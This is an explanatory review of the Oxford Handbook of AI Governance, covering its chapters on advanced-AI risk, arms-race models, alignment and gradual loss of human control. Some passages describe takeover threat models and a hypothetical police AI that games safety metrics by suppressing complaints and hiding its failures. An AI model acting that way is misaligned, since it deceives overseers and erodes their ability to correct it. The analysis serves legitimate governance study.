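# The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance and its treatment of advanced AI

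## What is the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, and how was it received?

*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) is a reference work from Oxford University Press, with 49 chapters and just over a thousand pages. The opening chapter, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), distinguishes two senses of the term. The descriptive sense refers to the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the normative sense refers to the effort to make those arrangements good. Besides the actions of governments, AI governance includes a company's rule about which customers may use its model, or a custom among researchers of withholding dangerous results.

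Most of the book deals with AI as agencies, firms, courts and armies were already using it around 2022. A few chapters discuss advanced AI, meaning systems much more capable than those of 2022, up to and beyond human level.

Seven scholars edited the volume, and Oxford's page for the book (2025) lists their posts. Justin Bullock (University of Washington), Yu-Che Chen (University of Nebraska at Omaha) and Matthew Young (Leiden) work in public administration and governance. Johannes Himmelreich is a philosopher who teaches public administration at Syracuse. Valerie Hudson works on international relations at Texas A&M, Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Baobao Zhang is a political scientist at Syracuse. Four of the seven work in or around public administration, which probably explains why so much of the book concerns public agencies. Korinek and Zhang also had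 positions at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches policy problems of advanced AI. All seven editors wrote or co-wrote at least one chapter.

### How and when it came out

Oxford put each chapter online once it had passed review, before the book came out. Princeton University Library's catalogue entry (2022), based on the website as of February 10, 2022, describes a handbook still in development, with a table of contents that would keep growing.

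The handbook's publication dates make citations confusing. The London School of Economics dates Kate Vredenburgh's chapter *Fairness* to 2022 but gives page numbers (129 to 148) from the printed volume, which appeared two years later. Library records variously date the online edition to 2022 and 2023. Citations that give different years for a chapter probably refer to the same chapter.

The printed volume is dated 2024 and was probably published in April. Bookwire, an American book listing, gives April, and the British bookseller Hive gives April 19. The German bookseller Schweitzer lists the e-book for April but the hardback for October 17. October looks too late for the hardback, because a Bavarian library record of the printed book, last changed on May 13, 2024, already has an exact page count. Oxford's page gives October 31, 2025, but that date belongs to a separate Indian edition with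 its own ISBN.

The chapters' writing dates matter more than the handbook's print date. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) appeared as a preprint in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. The evidence for the other chapters on advanced AI is weaker. Dafoe's chapter is dated 2022 and cites several of the others as 2022 works. The year alone doesn't show whether a chapter predates ChatGPT, but each chapter had to pass review before Oxford put it online, so their authors likely drafted them all before ChatGPT's release.

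The gap shows in a footnote where Whittlestone and Clarke explain what they mean by AI. Their examples are predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, translating text, and choosing moves in a board game. They treat the automation of journalism, creative writing and programming by language models as something that might happen. So the book is a poor source on what AI systems can now do, how many people use them, or what legislators did in response. The chapter on the European Union, for example, went to press before the Union gave its AI Act final approval in May 2024. But the early date makes the chapters on advanced AI more interesting to check, because later events are a fair test of predictions the writers made without knowing the outcome.

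### The nine parts

The page counts here come from the starting pages in Bullock and colleagues' table of contents and are accurate to within a page or two.

| Part | Subject | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Introduction and overview | 5 | 108 |
| II | Value foundations | 7 | 124 |
| III | Building a regulatory system | 6 | 130 |
| IV | Frameworks and approaches | 4 | 78 |
| V | Assessment and implementation | 5 | 92 |
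| VI | Views from the public, affected communities and tech workers | 5 | 88 |
| VII | Economics | 5 | 138 |
| VIII | Domestic policy | 5 | 102 |
| IX | International politics | 7 | 162 |

Part I contains most of the book's material on advanced AI. Besides the chapters by Dafoe and by Whittlestone and Clarke, it includes one by Korinek and Avital Balwit on whose goals an AI system should serve and one by Ben Garfinkel on historical comparisons. The fifth chapter, by K. Gretchen Greene, is more practical and discusses how to bring together people with different stakes in AI governance.

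Part II covers philosophy, and its chapters on justice and power are worth a closer look because their arguments don't depend much on which AI systems happen to exist. In *Fairness*, Vredenburgh starts from the fact that nearly everyone agrees biased algorithms are a problem, but there is no agreement about what to do. Vredenburgh argues that the remedy depends on whether the bias is a problem of fairness or of some other kind of justice. One attractive test of fairness is calibration, which requires a system's predictions to be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to. For example, if a bank's calibrated model gives some applicants a 20 percent risk of default, about 20 percent of the women with that score will default, and about 20 percent of the men.

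That seems to treat like cases alike. But the model may get its accuracy from social patterns that past injustice produced, and a bank that relies on it may deepen the disadvantage. Vredenburgh concludes that in an unjust society other values of justice should come before fairness, because fairness has no value without just background institutions. One could reply that an applicant still has a complaint if the bank treats two identical applications differently, however unjust the society. Some of the practical proposals don't depend on this conclusion, such as replacing cut-off scores with lotteries, possibly weighted, so that a person who falls just short of the threshold keeps some chance.

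Himmelreich and Lim take a similar approach in *AI and Structural Injustice*. They combine social-science explanations of how social structures disadvantage some groups with a theory of justice for judging those structures. By their account, an engineer who adjusts a hiring model until its error rates look right may not have fixed the actual problem.

Seth Lazar criticizes some proponents of the "AI ethics" principles that companies and governments publish for writing as if the only question were whether AI serves acceptable goals. In an abstract on the MINT Research website, Lazar points out that states, employers and the companies that run online platforms also use AI to exercise power over people, so it matters who they are and how they use that power, as well as what they use it for. Even a benevolent platform would be open to criticism if nobody chose it and nobody could remove it. More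 capable AI would presumably make this concern more serious.

Theodore Lechterman expresses more modest hopes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*. He holds that formal accountability can help expose and discourage gross wrongdoing even among people who disagree about which norms are right, and that making organizations explain their conduct can be a first step towards fuller regulation.

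Part III covers regulation. Hudson sets out the components of a regulatory system for decisions made with AI, and Brian Higgins, a lawyer at Blank Rome, discusses the legal elements of a permit scheme. Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors write about "AI loyalty", roughly the idea that an AI system should serve the person using it and not secretly serve the company that supplies it.

Part IV is the shortest, and much of it offers frameworks for public bodies. Roel Dobbe's chapter introduces system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the way machines, people and rules interact, as well as to faulty components. Part V is about checking whether these approaches work. Inioluwa Deborah Raji covers the forms that AI audits take, how auditors carry them out, and what happens afterwards. Raji has practical experience of the subject, and Whittlestone and Clarke cite Raji's earlier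 work with Joy Buolamwini as evidence that facial recognition software performed many times worse on darker faces.

Part VI includes Zhang's chapter on public opinion toward AI and a chapter by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan on the role of workers in AI ethics and governance. It also includes Toby Shevlane's chapter on structured access, which means letting people use an AI system through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane's chapter is slightly out of place here, since it concerns what developers should do with powerful systems.

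Part VII, on economics, includes chapters by Daniel Susskind on technological unemployment and by Korinek and Megan Juelfs on whether work has a future. It also contains the book's longest chapter, 47 pages by Daron Acemoglu on the harms of AI. Part VIII returns to what governments and regulated industries already do, including surveillance, smart cities, health care and consumer finance. Its first chapter is about how the US Social Security Administration uses AI in deciding cases. An earlier table of contents lists two of the chapter's four authors as agency staff, one of them retired.

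Part IX, on international politics, is the longest. Jeffrey Ding contrasts two views of AI in US-China relations. Technonationalism treats technology as a national asset in competition with other countries, while technoglobalism emphasizes the movement of ideas, people and goods across borders. Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, covers the European Union. Other chapters cover military AI, NATO and the role that countries of the Global South should have in governing AI.

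### Where advanced AI comes in

Four more terms recur in discussions of advanced AI, and all of them occur in Dafoe's chapter.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition without resembling a human mind, because only the size of its effects counts. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity could permanently lose its prospects even if everybody survived, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

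The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A standard example is a system that is meant to keep readers interested but is rewarded for clicks, and learns to show people whatever makes them angry. An externality is a side effect of one party's actions on others. Economists' usual example is a factory that pollutes a river. In AI, a developer might skip safety tests to launch first, keeping the profit while everyone else shares the danger.

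None of the 49 chapter titles mentions advanced AI, transformative AI or superintelligence, and the editors did not group the chapters by whether they cover these subjects, so deciding which ones count is a matter of judgment. Six chapters seem to make advanced AI a main concern: the first four of Part I, plus Shevlane's and the one by Korinek and Juelfs. Together they take up about 136 pages, or 13 percent of the pages in the nine parts. Including Acemoglu's long, borderline chapter raises the share to about 18 percent. A broader count might add Susskind's chapter on unemployment, or the one by Michael Horowitz, Shira Pindyck and Casey Mahoney on AI and the balance of power, but most of the book would still be about other subjects.

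The eight people who wrote those six chapters were also a fairly close group. According to the affiliations in the earlier table of contents, Dafoe was president of the Centre for the Governance of AI (and worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory), Garfinkel was its acting director, and Korinek led its work on economics. Garfinkel and Balwit were at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, while Whittlestone and Clarke were at Cambridge, in centers that study the future of intelligence and existential risk. When several of these chapters agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people who had never read each other's drafts, though this doesn't make their arguments any worse.

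### The reviews

The handbook seems to have received few reviews. Kevin Macnish reviewed it for *Computer Law & Security Review*, and Oxford's page quotes a passage from the review. Macnish calls the book "a fair starting point" for seeing how different disciplines view the problem, and recommends it to undergraduates and to academics new to the field. Macnish also finds many of the chapters clear and well written, and says they point the way to further research. The praise is measured, and it is for the book as an introduction rather than as a contribution to research. The publisher chose the passage to promote the book, so it doesn't show whether Macnish also had criticisms.

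The same page has a more positive quote from Thomas Schürmann of Delphi Nexus Stack, who calls the handbook a "must-read". The quote is listed without a journal and reads more like an endorsement than a review, so it deserves little weight.

Vahid Nick Pay reviewed the handbook in the journal *AI & Society*. The review, *AI governance* (Pay, 2025), is three pages long (volume 40, pp. 1975–1977). By June 22, 2024, about two months after the hardback came out, a PhilArchive listing (2024) already described the review as forthcoming. The listing has no abstract, and the bibliographic record doesn't show whether Pay's verdict was favorable.

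## What does Allan Dafoe's opening chapter argue?

Dafoe argues that AI could change economies, politics and war at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that the field of AI governance should be ambitious enough to match. The field would cover problems that courts already face, such as biased risk scores, and problems no institution yet handles, such as a race between great powers for the most capable systems. Dafoe favors "scalable governance", meaning work that addresses present problems and will still be useful when the stakes are extreme. He also sees little point in the quarrel between some researchers in AI ethics and those who focus on existential risk, because both groups want much of the same work done.

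### Four clusters of extreme risk

One cluster of risks combines inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism. If AI lowers workers' share of income and a few people capture most of the gains, the relative equality that supports democracy could erode. Surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons could also make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow.

Another risk is great-power war. Military AI systems could escalate a crisis faster than people can follow, or give one side such a large first-strike advantage that waiting seems unwise.

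Failures of control and alignment are probably what most people associate with advanced AI. Dafoe groups them with the older problem of political order. Societies have long struggled to control corporations, armies and political parties, and their solutions sometimes fail badly, as when generals stage a coup. AI that makes these organizations more powerful would make the two problems hard to separate.

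The last cluster is value erosion, Dafoe's term for competition pushing actors to give up things they value, not only safety, for an advantage.

All the harms except those in the control cluster could happen with AI that does exactly what its operators want. In a 2020 essay on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) website, Dafoe observed that many analyses of AI risk focus mainly on misuse or accidents. These categories leave out structural risk, where the harm comes from the situation people are in, such as a race.

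### How soon?

For his estimate of when advanced AI might arrive, Dafoe relies on a survey of machine learning researchers. Their median forecasts gave an 8 percent chance of broadly human-level AI within one decade, 22 percent within two, and more than 50 percent by 2060. The survey is older than the chapter. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, including Dafoe, report that they ran it in late 2019, so the 8 percent covers the years up to about 2029. They asked about machines able to do every, or almost every, task that people can do now.

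Some forecasters now expect something similar much sooner. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their dates had been moving all year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

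The November change came mostly from one assessment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 percent, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

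The two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a large group of researchers, while the November forecasts come from a handful of people who specialize in the question and already expected fast progress. Their milestone also emphasizes white-collar work, whereas the survey's definition covered nearly everything people do. But others have also moved toward earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year, though Mowshowitz also finds many skeptics. Even allowing for the skeptics and the differences between the forecasts, 8 percent by 2029 looks too low today. That matters for the rest of Dafoe's argument because several of his remedies are international institutions, which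 usually take years to build.

### Three ways of looking at AI

Dafoe offers three "lenses", each of which compares AI with a different set of historical examples.

AI can be seen as a general purpose technology, like steam engines and electricity, which were used in many activities and prompted further inventions (Garfinkel's chapter covers that history). Such technologies make economies grow, but they also disrupt established ways of life, and people who expect to lose out may resist. Early versions often look harmless. The first printing presses were cumbersome and the first railways slow, and their effects became revolutionary only after generations of improvement. General purpose technologies also tend to have military uses that are hard to separate from the peaceful ones, which makes arms control difficult.

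Seen as an information technology, AI is economically more like film or software. Training a model costs far more than running one copy of it, so large suppliers have an advantage and markets tend to concentrate. Consumption can also become more equal. Dafoe gives the example of a billionaire, whose books, navigation apps and video games are mostly the same ones available to a median earner.

Information technology also shifts power. The telegraph and radio let superiors directly instruct ambassadors and ship captains, who previously had to make many decisions alone. Autonomous weapons might centralize control further, since a commander could have civilians shot without needing officers who might refuse. But the printing press and modern encryption weakened central control, and Dafoe thinks it is too early to know whether AI will strengthen or weaken it.

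Dafoe thinks the most important and least developed lens is AI as an intelligence technology, meaning one that improves some entity's ability to solve cognitive tasks. The category includes the abacus, but also markets, bureaucracies, military general staffs and a monarch's chief adviser. A simple tool can bias its user, as when policymakers focus more on GDP than on people's wellbeing, while something that acts more independently may work against the person it is supposed to serve.

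Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. Dafoe's examples include Enron, the energy company that misrepresented its finances with an accounting firm's help, and President Kennedy's difficulties with the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Cuban Missile Crisis. With advanced AI, the agent might be both better informed and vastly more intelligent than the principal, who "may not even know what questions to ask".

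Dafoe concludes that social scientists should join the work on alignment because they have long studied oversight, transparency and whistleblowing. That seems right, but Dafoe doesn't show which of these methods would still work if nobody on the principal's side could follow what the agent was doing. Auditing Enron, for example, was possible because other accountants could understand the accounts once they saw them.

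### Does an institution fit the problem?

Dafoe's method for governance starts with externalities. The analyst asks who bears the side effects of an activity, and then whether any institution can deal with them. That depends on whether the institution covers the right territory and subject, legitimately represents the people affected, and has the technical knowledge, organizational ability, and enough influence to change behavior.

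Dafoe treats self-driving cars as a fairly manageable problem. The main externality is the danger to other road users, which traffic safety agencies already deal with, so he focuses on what has changed. Regulators would need new safety tests, including simulators and crash statistics from whole fleets. Courts would have to divide liability between manufacturers and users. Fleets would need protection from hackers who could take over every car at once, a danger ordinary cars didn't pose. Dafoe adds that public attention can be a poor guide to what matters. For example, the "trolley problem", about whom a car should kill when it must kill someone, is philosophically engaging but largely irrelevant to making roads safer.

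Institutions have more trouble when people disagree about the goal. Dafoe's example is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no system can equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and calibration (the test discussed in Vredenburgh's chapter) across groups at once. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and there is no settled agreement on this.

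Rivalry between great powers is the hardest case. No authority can make and enforce laws over states, so each state arms for its own security, which makes the others feel less secure. Even shared goals may not be enough. Almost everyone agrees that nuclear war would be bad, but the nuclear powers have never cut the world's arsenal to a few hundred warheads. Dafoe doesn't treat world government as an easy fix, because a single global authority might become a tyranny.

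### The race as a war of attrition

Dafoe thinks "arms race" is a poor name for the current contest, most of which concerns chips, supply chains, scientific strength and prestige. The danger is that governments come to see the contest as decisive and cut corners on safety, as Boeing appears to have done with its 737 MAX airliner. To estimate how much risk they might accept, Dafoe uses the war of attrition, a standard game in which two players keep raising the cost or danger until one gives up.

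In the textbook version, each player privately values the prize at *v*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prize is worth 1/2 on average. Each chooses a limit at which to quit. The player with the lower limit quits first, and both pay that lower amount because the costs have been rising for both.

To find the best limit, take a player with value *v* who is on the point of quitting. A rival who is still in the game must have a value above *v*. The chance that the rival quits during the next small step, *dv*, is *dv*/(1 − *v*), so staying in for that step brings an expected gain of *v* · *dv*/(1 − *v*). In equilibrium this equals the extra cost of staying in. Adding up the steps from zero gives the limit:

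*b*(*v*) = −*v* − ln(1 − *v*)

The lower of two such limits averages 1/6, which is a third of the average prize of 1/2. Dafoe's 33 percent comes from this ratio. He supposes that winning would improve on the status quo by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. Sacrificing a third of the prize then means accepting a 33 percent chance of nuclear war.

Dafoe describes this as the risk that a decision maker should be willing to race "up to". That wording is misleading, because a third is the average cost of a race and the formula puts no maximum on the cost a player will accept. A player who values the prize at 0.5 quits when the cost reaches 0.19, but one who values it at 0.9 holds out until 1.40, and one who values it at 0.99 until 3.62, more than three times what the prize is worth. Holding out that long can be rational because the player expects the rival to quit much earlier and, at each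 step, ignores the costs already incurred. The average quitting point is 1/2, equal to the average value of the prize.

Taken literally, the nuclear version can produce impossible probabilities. If the average prize is worth one nuclear war, a player with a value above roughly 0.7 has a limit above a 100 percent chance of war. Both players are above that level in about one race in eleven. So Dafoe's "good news", that rational actors don't race all the way to the bottom, holds for the average race but not every race. His remark that the game is equivalent to an all-pay auction also needs qualification. In the ordinary all-pay auction, all bidders pay their own bids, and with the same values nobody bids more than 1/2. The average payment is again 1/6, but the extreme outcomes don't occur.

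Dafoe then cites a related literature on "rent-seeking", in which competitors spend resources to win a prize, and reports that two players use up 50 percent of its value. That 50 percent is their combined spending. In the standard model, each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, and each spends a quarter of the prize's value. The comparable figures are therefore 33 and 25 percent per player, or 67 and 50 percent for the two together.

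Dafoe's reasons for thinking a real race could be worse matter more than the exact numbers. Leaders may be playing the game for the first time. Economists joke that the way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction for $10, because some bidders won't see the trap until they are in it. The risks are also hard to estimate because they are unprecedented. And a leader whose honor or regime is at stake may find backing down worse than the material loss.

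The model also assumes that each side can see how much risk the other is taking. That might be impossible with AI, and experts may not agree on what counts as safe. Each side could then believe that it is the careful one and take more risks in response to the other's supposed recklessness. This seems the most worrying of the reasons, because it could happen even if every leader is rational.

### Ways out of a race

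A country can slow down alone if its leaders see the danger more clearly, so better risk estimates should help. A rival may respond to that caution by pushing harder, which Dafoe expects to reduce the benefit but not eliminate it. Using force to stop a rival could be as dangerous as the race.

A cooperative solution needs agreement on what is too risky, a way to check compliance, and some incentive to comply. Checking compliance is the main obstacle, because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other side's military secrets. Dafoe suggests that impartial organizations could do some of this work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. They might also redirect competition for prestige towards something harmless.

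AI would probably be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Dafoe gives six reasons, from earlier work with Zaidi:

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Dangerous uses are easier to separate from peaceful ones | Dangerous and beneficial uses overlap heavily |
| Civilian value | Comparatively modest | Very large economic and scientific value |
| Diffusion | Fewer places have the key assets | Assets and innovation are spread around the world |
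| Understanding the risks | Easier | Harder |
| Verification and control | Outsiders can detect tests, and fuel and centrifuges are chokepoints | Cyber-weapons are hard to see, and computer hardware has many ordinary uses |
| Value of further progress | Levels off once a country can reliably retaliate | May stay high, which encourages more racing |

On the last point, Dafoe notes that China had kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades. China's arsenal has since grown well past that number, so the example is outdated, though a 300th warhead may still add little to deterrence.

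When Dafoe wrote, the United States and China were growing apart. China had effectively banned most Western AI services, and the United States was blocking China from buying the most advanced Dutch chipmaking equipment. Talks in 2026 went somewhat better. At a September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

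Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

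The difference matters because Dafoe expects cyber-conflict to move too fast for a person to approve each step, and a rule about launching major operations might not cover it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Dafoe says a cooperative solution needs, among other things, agreement about what is too risky and a way to check compliance. The two countries have the start of an agreement but have announced no way to check compliance.

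The competition also continued on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when a US rule took effect that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also extends license requirements to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, because of the risk that chips will be diverted. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

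Dafoe had identified hardware as among the most tangible things to control, at least for cyber operations, and the rule is consistent with that. But the United States is using chips to hold back a rival, while an arms-control agreement would have to use them to show that both sides were exercising restraint.

### Value erosion and the lessons of history

The same competitive pressure can erode privacy, equality or anything else that reduces a competitor's performance. In Dafoe's example, Mark Zuckerberg prepared talking points for testimony to Congress and planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe fears that in the long run competition could favor companies, countries or autonomous AI systems that are good at competing, and could lock in values nobody would have chosen.

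Dafoe argues that history is less reassuring than it looks, even though technology and competition have been around for a long time and life has mostly got better. It isn't obvious that people's circumstances improved after the agricultural revolution. They did improve after the industrial revolution, but perhaps because machines made human labor more productive and states came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces more labor than it complements, and governments no longer need their citizens' support, that reason for treating people well becomes weaker.

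This argument is a good reply to anyone who just extends the trend of the past two centuries, but it depends on how AI affects the value of labor. It also leaves out other reasons people might keep their rights, such as laws and habits that outlast the conditions that produced them. Dafoe says the mechanism needs much more study. Because value erosion is gradual, people may have time to notice it and coordinate a response, or they may never find it urgent enough to act.

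Dafoe ends with a comparison to the late 1920s, when some military analysts predicted that unstoppable bombers would drop poison gas on cities. They were wrong about the timing and the weapon, but right about the strategic logic, which nuclear weapons later made real. Dafoe suggests that the people who warned of "One World or None" after 1945 may likewise have been right that powerful technology and great-power competition can't coexist forever. That may be true, but a prediction that still counts as right when its timing and mechanism are wrong is very hard to refute, and the decades since 1945 without a nuclear war should count as some evidence against it.

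## What do other chapters say about loss of control, alignment and work?

Whittlestone and Clarke sort the harms of AI into five kinds. AI could make conflict more likely or more severe, leave society more exposed to attacks and accidents, concentrate power, weaken society's ability to solve problems, and cause people to lose control of the future. The list overlaps with Dafoe's four clusters of extreme risk but gives more space to the damage AI might do to public debate.

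For most of the harms, they start from something that had already happened and consider how it might play out with more capable systems. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms set off a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market that lasted about 36 minutes. Automated military decisions could escalate a conflict in the same way, and no authority above the two warring states could stop it. In another case, an image-recognition model mistook a stop sign for a yield sign after researchers made a tiny change to the picture. That weakness would matter much more if hospitals and transport systems relied on such models.

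### Losing control gradually

The argument about control is more speculative. Whittlestone and Clarke observe that human attempts to shape the world are so far the only goal-directed process influencing the future, and that automated decision-making could change this. They assume that AI will become able to do most tasks in the economy, from managing infrastructure to running corporations, and that people will want it to. They also assume that people may understand such systems too poorly to rule out a mismatch between a system's goals and its operator's.

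They think the assumption about understanding is perhaps the safer of the two, because training is a search for a model that scores well on some objective, and developers don't necessarily know how the resulting model produces its behavior. The model may therefore do something unexpected in a new setting. It may also pursue what people can measure instead of what they value. In Whittlestone and Clarke's example, a community uses AI in law enforcement to improve safety, and later finds that the system has raised the *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding information about failures.

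Police forces run by people have also manipulated their figures, but it would be new for a city to depend so heavily on the system that nobody was left who could notice the problem or take over the work.

Whittlestone and Clarke say that a slower takeover "may be more plausible" than the best-known versions of this worry, in which a single misaligned system rapidly becomes more intelligent. In the slower version, people don't quite realize they are losing control until society depends on AI almost completely. They don't defend this at length, but their other points support it. Failures are hard to see while the measurements look good, and competition pushes companies to deploy systems they haven't properly checked. The slower version also requires fewer assumptions, since no system has to surpass all the others.

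Whittlestone and Clarke support the assumption about ability by citing the money going into AI research, DeepMind's and OpenAI's stated goal of building human-level AI, and the improvements in language models that came just from making them larger. Their main examples were GPT-3 and a tool that suggested code to programmers. The early dates that Lifland and colleagues now forecast make the assumption easier to believe than it was in 2022, though a forecast doesn't show what AI can already do.

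An AI system's ability to do a task also doesn't mean people will want to hand over decisions to it. A client who buys an animation from an AI system still decides what to commission.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea of a gradual loss of control much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument resembles Dafoe's point that states may treat citizens well partly because they depend on those citizens, but it also covers economies and cultures. Companies have less reason to serve ordinary people who are no longer their workers or main customers. Loss of control in one area could spread to others, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

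This version doesn't depend on any AI system disobeying its operator, so it would still apply even if Whittlestone and Clarke were wrong about alignment. Its main weakness is that people would still have votes and property, and might use them. Kulveit and colleagues expect these sources of influence to weaken as well, but how quickly is very uncertain.

### Whose goals?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, complain that many definitions of alignment refer to "our" goals without specifying who "we" are. This matters if AI systems could obey their operators and still leave everyone else worse off. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two problems. Direct alignment means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. Social alignment means that its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account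 everyone the system affects.

Their clearest example is a recommendation system that Mark builds to keep users of a social network engaged. It does, but it also makes them more politically polarized. If Mark finds out and carries on, the system has direct alignment but lacks social alignment, because the polarization is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than Mark. If the polarization instead dismays Mark, the same system fails at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

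The code is identical in both versions but the remedy isn't. A dismayed Mark needs a better objective and some engineers. An indifferent Mark already has the system he wants, so somebody else has to give him a reason to change it. (Whether recommendation systems really do increase polarization is disputed. Whittlestone and Clarke point out that only the companies have the data for a thorough analysis, and they have little incentive to publish it.)

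Even direct alignment is hard, because an operator has to work out what the goal is, convey it to the system, and get the system to carry it out, and each step can fail. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a man who tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, and wakes his boss instead because his brother is listed as "Jonathan".

Social alignment adds the problem that society may not have a consistent goal to convey. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority votes can go round in a circle. Suppose three people vote on whether a social network should show the most engaging posts, the newest posts, or fewer political posts:

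| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Engaging | Newest | Less politics |
| Ben | Newest | Less politics | Engaging |
| Cara | Less politics | Engaging | Newest |

Two of the three prefer engaging posts to the newest posts, two prefer the newest posts to less politics, and two prefer less politics to engaging posts. Whichever option the network chooses, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved a more general result of this kind, so Korinek and Balwit don't expect anyone to write down a complete set of social preferences for an AI system to follow.

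They settle for a partial ranking, in which a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the choices on which society generally agrees, such as saving lives. Such a system can still harm some people. For example, a company's AI system can hurt a rival by taking its customers, but society accepts this kind of competition. The standard is practical, but it gives no guidance on the questions people argue about most. The polarizing recommendation system might meet this standard if enough people prefer polarization to a duller feed.

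Social alignment needs institutions as well as engineering. Operators have a strong motive to solve direct alignment, because otherwise the product doesn't do what they want, but social alignment "may be an afterthought". Existing laws and customs already restrain operators to some extent, but some of the old rules relied on certain things being expensive. When surveillance took a lot of labor, governments reserved it for important suspects, and a law against watching everybody would have been redundant. AI makes mass surveillance cheap, so the law now has to limit it.

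Korinek and Balwit also want some norms to apply directly to AI systems and not only to the people who run them. This could make enforcement easier, since a regulator can check a lending algorithm for bias more easily than the separate decisions of many loan officers. Where a ban would be excessive, they suggest taxes. A tax on online tracking would reduce the amount of it, and the revenue could go to the people whose privacy the tracking invades.

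### How fast does society change?

Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is starting to look like a general purpose technology. Earlier ones, such as electricity and the digital computer, brought about broad economic, military and political changes, but usually very gradually and at different times in different places, because of various frictions and barriers. But if AI eventually replaced human labor in most domains, the closest comparisons would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

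The first half is fairly conventional among economists. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) also treats AI as a probable general purpose technology whose full effects will take time because they require broad reorganization of the economy. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications and adopting those applications, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organizations change.

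Rapid progress in the laboratory alone therefore wouldn't refute them, since a system may be able to do a job years before companies reorganize to use it.

Whittlestone and Clarke give some reasons to expect faster change than in the past. Unlike steam engines, software can be copied without limit and distributed instantly, and venture capital now funds new uses quickly. One could reply that the chips and electricity needed to run the software are harder to scale up.

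The two halves of Garfinkel's argument are also in tension. Past change was slow largely because people had to learn new skills and redesign their workplaces. AI that could replace most human labor could do much of that work, so the spread of electricity may be a poor guide to how long such a change would take. Laws, contracts and trust would presumably still slow it down.

### An economy that doesn't need workers

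In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), an expanded version of their chapter, Korinek and Juelfs ask what would happen to wages in Garfinkel's more extreme case. Technological progress has raised wages roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, but Korinek and Juelfs see no economic law that guarantees this. Progress could reduce the demand for labor so much that wages fall while output rises, and machines could eventually become perfect substitutes for workers. The last stage is economic redundancy, in which machines do every valuable task for less than it costs to keep a worker alive.

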